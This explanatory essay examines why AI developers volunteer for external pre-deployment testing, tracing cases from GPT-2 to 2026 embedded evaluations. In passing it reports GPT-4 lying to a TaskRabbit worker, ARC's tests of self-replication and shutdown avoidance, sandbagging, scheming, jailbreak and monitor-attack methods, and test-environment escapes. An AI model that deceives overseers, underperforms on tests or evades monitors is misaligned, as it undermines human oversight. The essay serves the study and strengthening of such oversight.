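# Why frontier AI developers commission external pre-deployment testing

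## What external pre-deployment testing is, and the rival explanations for it

External pre-deployment testing is the practice of letting people outside an artificial intelligence (AI) company test one of its models before the public can use it. The companies in question are frontier developers ("developers" from here on), which train some of the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google are among the best known. The testers come from nonprofit organisations, security firms and government institutes. They look mainly for dangerous abilities and tendencies, testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, how long it can work without supervision, and whether it deceives the people who oversee it.

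External pre-deployment testing is mostly not required by law. A developer that volunteers for it gives outsiders early access to its most valuable product and risks embarrassing findings. There are at least seven explanations for why developers do this, ranging from a sincere wish for expert help to a calculated effort to avoid legislation.

### How a test runs

A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts over weeks or months. The developer saves copies, called checkpoints, along the way. For an external test, it gives a team of evaluators access to one checkpoint, usually through an interface that takes queries and returns the model's answers, so the weights never leave the developer's servers. The evaluators then apply their own methods. They may ask the model hundreds of questions with known answers or have it operate on a practice computer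 network. They may also do red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model behave harmfully or to defeat its safeguards.

The results go to the developer, which can strengthen the safeguards, delay the release or go ahead. When it releases the model, it publishes a system card, which reports the developer's own safety tests and sometimes summarises the outside evaluators' tests. Evaluators may also publish a longer account, though OpenAI's terms require the company to review and approve it first.

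OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the external testing of GPT-5, which the company released that August. Outside teams examined how well the model could work alone on long tasks, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems, and looked for signs that it would deceive its overseers. OpenAI gave them early checkpoints and some of its own results, and agreed not to retain data from a team's queries where the team needed this. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a set of test questions loses its value once a developer can see it and train on it.

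Some outside work involves no hands-on testing. OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models for anyone to download, which raised the worry that a malicious user could train them further for biological or cyber attacks. OpenAI tested this itself, because few outsiders have the equipment, and asked outside reviewers to criticise the method. It adopted some of their recommendations and gave reasons for rejecting others. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, it also invited biology experts to try their own scenarios and score how much the model would help a novice.

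### Who does the testing

First-party testing is done by a developer's own staff, second-party testing by a contractor acting for the developer, and third-party testing by a body independent of the developer. Independence matters because of a trade-off that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes: a company knows its own model from the inside but has a conflict of interest when it makes claims about it, while outsiders are more credible but often lack access.

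Real arrangements seldom fit one category. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. OpenAI describes its outside testers as third parties, but its published contract excerpts call them "Supplier" and their work "Services". Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the developers' industry body, distinguishes three functions of outside assessment: confirming the developer's own results, checking its claims by different methods, and supplementing its staff when it lacks expertise or capacity. The third function is close to second-party testing, even though the report calls it third-party. Because the boundary is blurred, "evaluator" here means any outside organisation that tests a developer's models or safety practices, whoever pays it.

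The best-known testers include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures how long a task a model can complete on its own and reviews developers' risk assessments. Apollo Research specialises in testing for scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tests what models know about handling dangerous viruses and related subjects. Irregular tests how well models can attack computer systems.

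Two testers are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the British government founded in 2023 as a safety institute and renamed in 2025, tests models under voluntary agreements. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's model-testing centre, began as the US AI Safety Institute, took the name CAISI in 2025 and became CAISSI in 2026. Anthropic says governments bring knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling that private evaluators may not have. CAISI has applied some of this knowledge to products as well as models. OpenAI reports that CAISI staff looked for security holes in ChatGPT Agent in July 2025.

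### How much evaluators can see

At the lowest level of access, an evaluator can only send queries and read the answers. This protects the developer's secrets well, but when the model refuses a task, the evaluator cannot tell whether it is unable to do the task or its safety training stopped it. Developers therefore sometimes supply a helpful-only model, a version that answers any request, including harmful ones. They may also switch off the filters that screen queries and answers. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that testers of hacking ability work with reduced safeguards for this reason.

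Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a developer can let evaluators read it. OpenAI says this helped its testers spot sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability because it detects a test. The suspicion of sandbagging is also the main argument for giving evaluators deeper access. Apollo Research warns that a deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well during it and differently after release, so its answers alone would mislead evaluators.

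With access to model internals, evaluators can inspect the numbers inside the model as it runs, or retrain it on their own data. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes partial ("grey-box") from full ("white-box") access to internals. It classes all other access, including access to helpful-only versions and visible reasoning, as "black-box". Each step up in access makes the findings more reliable but reveals more about the model. Even grey-box access to the probabilities that a model assigns to its next words can let an evaluator work out the model's size and architecture.

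Evaluators can also examine the developer itself. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report that Anthropic wrote in 2025, it received unredacted internal material, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the developer, with access to its internal systems, documents and staff. Anthropic began one in October 2026. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic. These cases are exceptions, as Brundage and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user.

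Charnock and colleagues treat information about the model and the time allowed for testing as dimensions separate from access to the model itself. This separation makes sense because full access for two days may yield less than plain queries over a month. An early checkpoint may differ a good deal from the released version, while a late one leaves little time to act on what the evaluators find. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently many outside tests used the final checkpoint shortly before release, by which time a developer may have been using the model internally for months. UK AISI has argued for testing at intervals over a model's whole life, including after major updates.

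### Why volunteering is puzzling

Testing burdens the developer at every stage. Its staff must set up secure access and supervise it, and a long test can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several developers may carry know-how from one to another, that a helpful-only model is dangerous if malicious people get access to it, and that alarming results damage the developer's reputation if they become public.

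Accidents have already happened during external testing. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a configuration error had let models reach the internet during hacking exercises that Irregular ran in a supposedly isolated environment. After its own incidents in outside test environments, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of security practices.

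Developers take on these burdens under very little legal compulsion. Brundage and colleagues describe participation as voluntary and concentrated among a few developers. Softer pressure has grown, however. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, and several companies pledged in the White House accord of September 2026 to work with outside auditors or evaluators. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, lists third-party evaluation among the main instruments of transparency. Outside testing was established practice at several developers before any of these documents existed.

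Charnock and colleagues infer from companies' willingness to volunteer that the benefits of wider access may well outweigh the drawbacks. But volunteering shows at most that developers benefit overall from the access they already give. It doesn't show that they would gain from giving more, or what the benefit is. A developer that tests to catch dangers would want evaluators to have more access, while one that tests so that it can say it has tested already gets that benefit from the current access.

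### Seven explanations and what each predicts

The table lists the seven motives and, for each, the conduct to expect from a developer with no other motive. These expectations are inferences from the motives, to be compared with the record.

| Why the developer tests | When it tests | Whom it chooses | Time and access it gives | What it lets the public see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside expertise: to find dangers that its own staff would miss | Early enough to change the model, above all when a model nears a dangerous ability | Specialists in fields where it lacks staff, data or security clearance | As much as the work needs, including helpful-only versions | A side issue, since private findings serve just as well |
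| Avoiding binding law: to persuade legislators that they need not act | While a bill is under debate, and less once the threat passes | Names that legislators respect, on terms the developer controls | Enough to say truthfully that outsiders tested the model | Reassuring summaries |
| Preparing for expected law: to have a procedure running before a duty begins | In the run-up to the date when a law takes effect | Bodies likely to meet the law's standard of independence and skill | The amount that the law or code specifies | Reports in the form that a regulator will want |
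| Bargain with governments: to gain partnership or goodwill for early access | Before releases that matter to national security, varying with political relations | Government institutes ahead of private evaluators | Whatever officials ask for | Little, since the results go to officials |
| Legal defence: to be able to prove reasonable care in court | Before every major release, so that none lacks a record | Established testers whose word a court would accept | At least what rivals give | Tests passed and problems fixed, with little about problems left open |
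| Reputation: to look safer than rivals to customers and investors | Just before launch, and more after a rival announces tests | Evaluators whose names buyers recognise | Too little to delay the launch | Favourable results, prominently, with the tester's name |
| Staff pressure: to keep and attract researchers who worry about safety | After resignations or internal disputes, and on models in internal use too | Evaluators whom the researchers respect | Enough to satisfy people who know what a serious test takes | Enough detail for employees and recruits to judge the test |

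Much of the evidence fits several explanations. A developer that hires METR may want METR's skill, METR's good name or the approval of the developer's own researchers. Evidence is useful when one motive would produce it and another would not. For example, deep, early and unpublished testing counts against reputation as the motive, because a developer can learn from results it keeps private but gets no credit for a test it cannot mention.

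Preparing for a law and trying to avoid one are harder to tell apart as explanations, because both lead a developer to test more while a bill is pending and less if it fails. If the bill passes, a developer that was preparing for it will fit its tests to the text of the law before the duty begins, while one that hoped to avoid it no longer has a reason to do more than the minimum. If the motive is legal defence, a lawyer might advise against commissioning a test when the developer could not fix what it found before release, since a warning that the company ignored is evidence against it.

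None of these motives excludes the others. A large developer employs safety researchers, lawyers, lobbyists and salespeople, and one test can serve all their purposes. Brundage and colleagues, who argue for stricter audits, list the benefits to developers: catching problems before they become costly incidents, winning the trust of business customers and governments, having evidence for court, and standing out in competitive bids. That list covers several rows of the table. We can still ask which motive makes the difference at the margin, for instance whether the evidence suggests that testing would shrink if the threat of legislation disappeared.

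Developers' own statements are of limited help in choosing between the rival explanations. OpenAI says that outside testing validates its safety claims and protects against blind spots. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything that bears on them, because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. It adds that evaluators can examine this material and report their conclusions. Both companies' reasons are sensible and may well be sincere, but a company that tested purely to head off legislation would give the same ones.

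Promises are a little more informative, because we can compare them with what developers then do. On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. The blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but judged that they fell short of the pledge.

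Actions that could harm a developer's own interests are even better evidence. Before Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic then agreed that it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It kept only a right to make narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. This concession exposes the company to the publication of unfavorable findings, which its statements about accountability did not.

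## How outside testing began, 2019 to 2023

Outside testing began before the laws and pledges that now cover it. In 2019, OpenAI let university researchers study GPT-2, an early language model, before its full release. The White House did not collect voluntary commitments from developers until July 2023. The few cases from the years between differ from one another, but they show what developers did before governments asked for anything.

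### GPT-2 and its research partners

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could continue a few lines of text for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had trained four versions, from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters (weights), and worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It therefore released only the smallest version at first. The 355-million-parameter version followed in May, the 774-million one in August and the largest in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that spreading the releases over nine months gave time to study the risks as the models grew.

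During those months four outside groups studied GPT-2 by agreement with the company. Researchers at Cornell University studied how easily people fall for disinformation written by the model, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined what extremists could do with it. A University of Oregon group tested it for bias, and researchers at the University of Texas at Austin examined whether statistical methods could tell its text from human writing. Partners received the model itself for research, a secure interface to the larger versions, or both.

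Cornell researchers Kreps and McCain had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* article, picked the most readable results and asked people whether they found them credible. About 66% of the ratings for the 355-million-parameter version were favourable. The two larger versions scored around 75%, statistically similar to genuine articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than going from 355 million to 774 million, which suggested that releasing the largest model would add little to the existing danger.

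The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing and found that it picked up the nuances of each ideology fairly quickly. An existing detector missed most of the text these retrained models produced, although it almost never mistook human writing for machine-generated text.

OpenAI released the full model anyway. It had found little evidence of misuse, and withholding the model was becoming less useful because students at Brown University had already published a similar one. Solaiman and colleagues also listed the partners' work among the reasons for their confidence. It's hard to say how much that work influenced the decision, but the partners reported while OpenAI could still have changed its mind.

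The agreements required partners to report on their progress every four weeks and to give OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. Partners also needed OpenAI's approval to publish, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 do not limit its reasons for refusing. The 2019 terms heavily limited OpenAI's liability but left the partner's unlimited.

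### Proposals for audits and red teams

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 divided researchers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a review of release methods, describes both the resulting debate and the continued support for staged release. By then, people inside and outside OpenAI had begun to ask how outsiders could routinely check a developer's claims.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) gave the fullest early answer to why AI developers would commission outside testing. Its dozens of co-authors came from OpenAI, Google, universities and policy institutes. They began by observing that companies had published many non-binding ethical principles, and that outsiders could not tell whether a company followed its own. They argued that passengers trust aircraft because of the laws and institutions behind airline safety, and that AI had few comparable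 ones.

Brundage and colleagues proposed third-party auditing as one remedy. An independent auditor would see information that a company cannot publish, such as trade secrets and personal data, and would report whether the company's claims about safety or privacy were accurate. The auditor could be a body with government-backed power to punish, part of the government itself, or a private expert organisation. A company could also audit itself and publish some of the results. Brundage and colleagues did not settle who would pay, and recommended a task force to work on it.

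Brundage and colleagues also recommended red teaming. Developers often fail to foresee how others will misuse a system, and people who did not build it may find it easier to think like an attacker. Few developers then had experts in threat modelling or in attacks on machine-learning systems. The group proposed a professional community of red teamers drawn from many organisations, which would spread the cost and give small companies access to skills they could not afford.

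The authors hoped that if each developer could verify its competitors' conduct, all of them would feel less pressure to cut corners, and audits would therefore serve companies as well as the public. They also wrote that private auditing should complement government regulation, so at least some of the OpenAI employees who promoted outside scrutiny in 2020 were not offering it as an alternative to law. Their view did not bind OpenAI's management, though, and someone who wants to keep regulators away can still use a sincere proposal later.

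Other researchers soon noticed that auditors picked by a developer might avoid publishing unflattering results for fear of being shut out next time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) includes a proposal for a neutral "staged release board" that would decide who gets early access to a model. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) adds that reputation, with support from government and civil society, would help give companies a reason to submit to audits. OpenAI nevertheless chose its own testers for the models that followed.

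### Experts for DALL-E 2 and crowdworkers at Anthropic

In 2022 OpenAI assembled an outside red team for DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. The company chose people for their knowledge of particular fields. They looked for biased portrayals, harassment, disinformation and copyright infringement, among other harms.

Anthropic tried a very different method the same year, on research models. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker talked to a chatbot and tried to make it behave badly, choosing the more harmful of two possible replies at every turn. After the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations.

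The chatbot ran on models of three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and each size came in four types:

- a plain language model
- a model given sample conversations in which an assistant behaves well
- a model that drafted 16 replies and showed only the two that a scoring program judged least harmful
- a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to be helpful and harmless

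Workers did not know which model they were attacking. They made 38,961 attacks, nearly half of them on the largest model of the second type, because Anthropic used those conversations to train the scoring program.

The models trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew, while size made little difference to the other types. The 16-draft models resisted attacks best at every size, though largely by dodging questions. The sample conversations gave hardly any protection, which contradicted an earlier Anthropic result from a fixed set of test questions. In this case, people trying to break a model found a weakness that a standard test had missed.

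The same study shows the limits of recruiting outsiders in bulk. About 50 of the workers made about 80% of the attacks, and a few raised their earnings by reusing one template with small changes. Some attacks, such as requests for instructions to build a bomb or make methamphetamine, took expertise to judge, and Anthropic's researchers were not sure that the workers had it. None of the workers asked for malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on code. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found a type of attack missing from the released data, in which the user asks the model to play a malevolent character. Ganguli and colleagues suggested bringing in third-party organisations with expertise in particular dangers. The study supports the expertise explanation only for testers who know something the developer doesn't.

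The workers were independent of Anthropic only in that they were not employees. The company wrote their instructions, paid them and decided what to publish. It published the attacks, including successful ones, after filtering out possible personal information. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that most organisations have strong reasons to keep such findings private, since publishing them can be embarrassing.

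### GPT-4 and ARC Evals

OpenAI combined the two approaches when it prepared GPT-4 for launch in March 2023, using both specialist red teamers and an independent organisation with its own test. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI wrote that it had engaged more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security to attack the model. It thanked them by name and added that taking part did not mean endorsing its plans for the model.

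ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) that later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could escape human control in practice by gaining money and computing power, copying itself to new machines and avoiding shutdown. A chatbot that only answers questions can do none of this, so the team connected the model to a program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The team then gave the model individual tasks that such an escape would involve.

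ARC Evals concluded from these preliminary experiments that the versions it had tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. According to OpenAI, ARC Evals had early access to several versions of GPT-4 but could not fine-tune them (train them further on examples of the task), and it never received the version that OpenAI released. The released version handled longer texts and solved problems better, and both improvements were relevant to the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that ARC Evals would have to test the final version, with its own fine-tuning, before anyone could make "a reliable judgment" of these abilities.

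OpenAI released GPT-4 without waiting for that work. A negative result on a weaker version gives some reassurance, since a model that fails badly is unlikely to succeed after modest improvements. But the released model had improved in the relevant abilities, and nobody knew how much fine-tuning would add. The Middlebury researchers had been able to retrain GPT-2 in 2019, so in this respect they had more access than the testers of GPT-4, a far more capable model.

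Public discussion of the tests focused on one episode. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment. Press accounts gave more attention to this lie than to the finding that the model had failed at the larger task. Some people also mistook the exercise for an audit.

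### Pilots, and METR's correction

ARC Evals also worked with Anthropic on its model Claude. Later in 2023, ARC Evals published its first public report, on agents built from GPT-4 and Claude, and called it a pilot study for the kind of test that safe development would require. It tested the agents for abilities it named "autonomous replication and adaptation", and they completed only the easiest tasks. According to METR's *Updates*, ARC announced in September 2023 that the team would become a separate organisation, and the team took the name METR in December.

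Under its new name, METR, the organisation wrote that it had never meant to claim it had audited anyone, and that people should not regard GPT-4 or Claude as audited. It described the work as "informal pilots" or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was no formal expectation that its findings would inform the decision to release, and it had lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs. METR said that it wanted formal arrangements with guaranteed access but did not yet have any.

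OpenAI, by contrast, said in 2025 that it had supported "independent evaluations" of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. Both accounts can be literally true, since ARC Evals did run its own tests on early checkpoints, but they differ on what such tests can establish. On that point METR is more credible, because an evaluator gains little by playing down its own importance. OpenAI does deserve credit for publishing the test's main limitations at the time of release.

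### Which explanations the early years favour

No law required outside testing at the time, so developers must have had other reasons to begin it. The need for outside expertise explains the GPT-2 testing well. OpenAI picked specialists in terrorism, disinformation and bias, gave them deep access and months to work, and could still have acted on what they found. The same need explains the DALL-E 2 red team, but it explains the GPT-4 pilot less well. A developer that tested only to learn about dangers would have wanted results on the model it was about to release, or would at least have planned to use the results it had. Perhaps OpenAI saw the pilot as a way to help develop testing methods that did not yet exist, which is close to how METR described it.

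Staff initiative has good support as an explanation. Amanda Askell and Jack Clark co-wrote the GPT-2 report and the 2020 proposals while working at OpenAI, and later co-wrote Anthropic's red-teaming study. Elizabeth Barnes, another OpenAI co-author of the 2020 proposals, went on to lead ARC Evals. A small circle of researchers who believed in this kind of testing carried it from one organisation to the next. This differs from the staff pressure described earlier because these researchers were often designing the tests themselves and did not have to push a reluctant employer. Staff initiative is also hard to separate from the search for expertise, since the employees who wanted tests were the ones who knew which outsiders had the right skills.

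Reputation probably played some part by 2023. OpenAI could name a respected outside group in the documents for its most important launch without much delay. But it also printed a list of reasons not to rely on the result, which a company interested only in appearances would have left out. Reputation also doesn't easily explain why Anthropic released its attack data, although the attacks were on research models rather than products, so it had no customers to lose.

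The explanations that involve governments are nearly impossible to test on these years. Developers had some reason to think about legislation, since OpenAI staff had spoken to the US Congress about GPT-2, and Brundage and colleagues noted in 2020 that policymakers were beginning to constrain developers. But no American bill on pre-release testing was advancing, so companies had none to head off and no particular legal standard to prepare for. They could not bargain with government testers until Britain founded the first safety institute in late 2023. The legal defence explanation is equally hard to test. A confidential test of a version that was never sold would be poor evidence of care in court, but companies may have relied on such tests only because they had not yet consulted a lawyer.

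The early years also provide little evidence about whether voluntary testing lasts. GPT-2 was a research model, and OpenAI lost no sales by delaying its release for nine months. GPT-4 was a commercial product, and its testers could do less than GPT-2's. Two cases are too few to show a trend, and OpenAI also had good reason to be more cautious with GPT-4, which was more dangerous to share.

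## The developers' account: outside experts find what internal teams miss

Developers give three main reasons for outside testing. Outsiders question assumptions that company staff take for granted, they bring methods and knowledge that the staff lack, and they can report on evidence too sensitive to publish. The record from 2025 and 2026 offers some support for each reason, though the developers wrote much of it.

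### Blind spots and outside methods

A team that builds a model, designs its safety tests and works towards a launch date may accept a reassuring result too easily. OpenAI calls this danger "self-confirmation" in its November 2025 post on external testing and says outside assessors guard against it.

OpenAI sorts its outside work into independent evaluations, in which a team applies its own methods, methodology reviews, like the one for gpt-oss, and probing by experts, such as the biologists who tried GPT-5. These experts can notice things a fixed set of questions would miss, such as whether a novice gets practical help at each step or only a summary.

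METR ran an independent evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to METR (2026), OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a version without safeguards, the model's raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR then tested the model on its own suite of software tasks, so OpenAI could see how the model did on a test OpenAI had not designed. METR warned, however, that the result depended heavily on the methods it chose.

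Outsiders have also found weaknesses that insiders did not know about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In October METR reported similar discoveries at OpenAI, where one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had also spent three weeks. Neither exercise tested a model awaiting release, but both are good evidence that internal teams miss weaknesses, because one or two people found new vulnerabilities within weeks in defences that each company relied on.

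### The gpt-oss review

The 2025 review of OpenAI's gpt-oss models shows how outside criticism can change a test. Before releasing the weights, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could train the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to reach the "High" danger level in OpenAI's safety framework, either in biology and chemistry or in hacking.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers deliberately trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. It did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was itself below the High capability level in both fields. In biology, it was at most slightly more capable than other open-weight models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High.

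The conclusion depends on how well OpenAI's researchers did the training. If they did it badly, a more skilled attacker could get more capability out of the model, and the comparison with o3 would be falsely reassuring. OpenAI asked outsiders to look for such mistakes and, over several weeks, gave them records of test runs and details of its training method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI says the reviewers' feedback led it to change the final training procedure.

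The experiment's results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models. OpenAI does not say in its post how much the changes moved the scores, so readers cannot tell whether the reviewers caught a serious error or improved a test that was already sound. METR also says that the scope was intentionally narrow and that OpenAI's guidelines determined which recommendations were relevant. The reviewers had less of the necessary equipment and experience than OpenAI, so they mainly provided a second opinion.

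### Accounting for evidence that must stay secret

Anthropic's October 2026 explanation of its work with evaluators is more about what the public can know than about what the company might miss. Evaluators are to report on the evidence the company will not publish itself. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and evaluators' understanding of them.

Anthropic compares this with bank supervision. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, so regulators post examiners inside it to notice dangerous behaviour early. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that bank examiners enter under legal powers, while METR works at Anthropic by invitation.

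Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) summarises four things that Anthropic says evaluators need. They need the expertise to notice when a test goes wrong, for instance because a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. They need financial and operational independence from the company. They also need access to how the company trained its models and how its safeguards work, and the freedom to publish. A developer that only wanted to learn about dangers would care about expertise and access but have little use for freedom to publish, which matters when the developer wants other people to believe the result.

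In a November 2026 review, METR used internal data and staff interviews to conclude that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic learned little from the review on those points, but the public got an estimate that did not come from the company. McCandlish also acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot, which made METR's work harder for others to check. Readers must therefore rely on METR's judgement for much that they would otherwise have had to take on Anthropic's word.

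### Nuclear secrets

Governments know some things that no private evaluator can offer. The clearest example is nuclear weapons design, which the US government keeps secret because the information would help other countries or terrorists build such weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats this information as secret from the moment it exists, unless the government declassifies it. The government interprets the Act to cover even information that a private citizen works out alone.

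This makes it very hard for a developer alone to test a model's nuclear knowledge. Without people who know the secrets, the developer cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. If it compiled a reliable answer key, it would hold the information that the law protects.

In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff see it.

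Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email, and announced it on 21 August 2025. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the classifier is meant to distinguish a scientist asking about reactors from a spy seeking weapons secrets. The NNSA could not share classified material for testing, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations, so they generated artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier labeled them correctly.

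Anthropic reports that in preliminary testing the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Since every error was a missed weapons query, these figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were weapons queries. If the test used about 300 prompts, roughly 80 were harmless. With no false alarms in 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4% at the 95% confidence level.

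False alarms matter because real conversations about nuclear weapons are rare. Suppose 10 of a million conversations were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. It would catch nine or ten of the dangerous ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East. A second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who did not know it was running. The evidence suggests that the classifier is useful but needs a second check. Anthropic could not have built it the same way without the NNSA's list.

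### Biology, chemistry and hacking

Less of the knowledge needed to test models in biology, chemistry and hacking is secret, and private organisations such as SecureBio and Irregular work in some of these fields. But government testers bring together specialists who are hard to assemble elsewhere. UK AISI, for example, put biosecurity specialists and experts in attacking AI systems on one team. By September 2025, CAISI had been testing OpenAI's models for more than a year, covering hacking and chemical and biological dangers.

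UK AISI also built a practice network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts. A government institute that tests several companies' models can use such a network to compare one company's model with a rival's unreleased one, which a developer couldn't do even if it built a similar network.

The most detailed accounts of what government testers found date from 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI discovered two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites they had logged in to. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but further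 analysis showed otherwise. Its demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

UK AISI spent longer on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. From May 2025 it looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards, helpful-only models and the internal reasoning of the programs that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. After each round of attacks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and UK AISI tested them again. UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by changing its products, correcting how it enforced its rules and retraining some of its filters, though it gives no times for these repairs.

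OpenAI says UK AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. It adds that the institute had information and privileges that real attackers lack, so some of the flaws would have been much harder for attackers to find. This access made the testing more productive, but it also makes the number of reports a poor measure of the danger to the public.

Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guard its models against misuse, and let them test some before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found weaknesses before and after release, and Anthropic patched some of them directly. In one case it decided a patch would not be enough and restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. Anthropic doesn't say how long any of this took.

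These accounts call for some caution because OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI published them on the same day, as joint publicity for work they all wanted to continue. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls the collaboration successful but leaves the details to the companies' posts. But the description of a flaw serious enough to make Anthropic redesign its safeguards is hard to dismiss as advertising, because it is embarrassing to the company.

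Government testers sometimes learn from how a model behaves during a test as well as from its results. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers during its hacking tests of OpenAI models. OpenAI says the institute stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour. A more isolated test environment might have prevented the incident, but the institute noticed it and told OpenAI.

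### What outside findings changed

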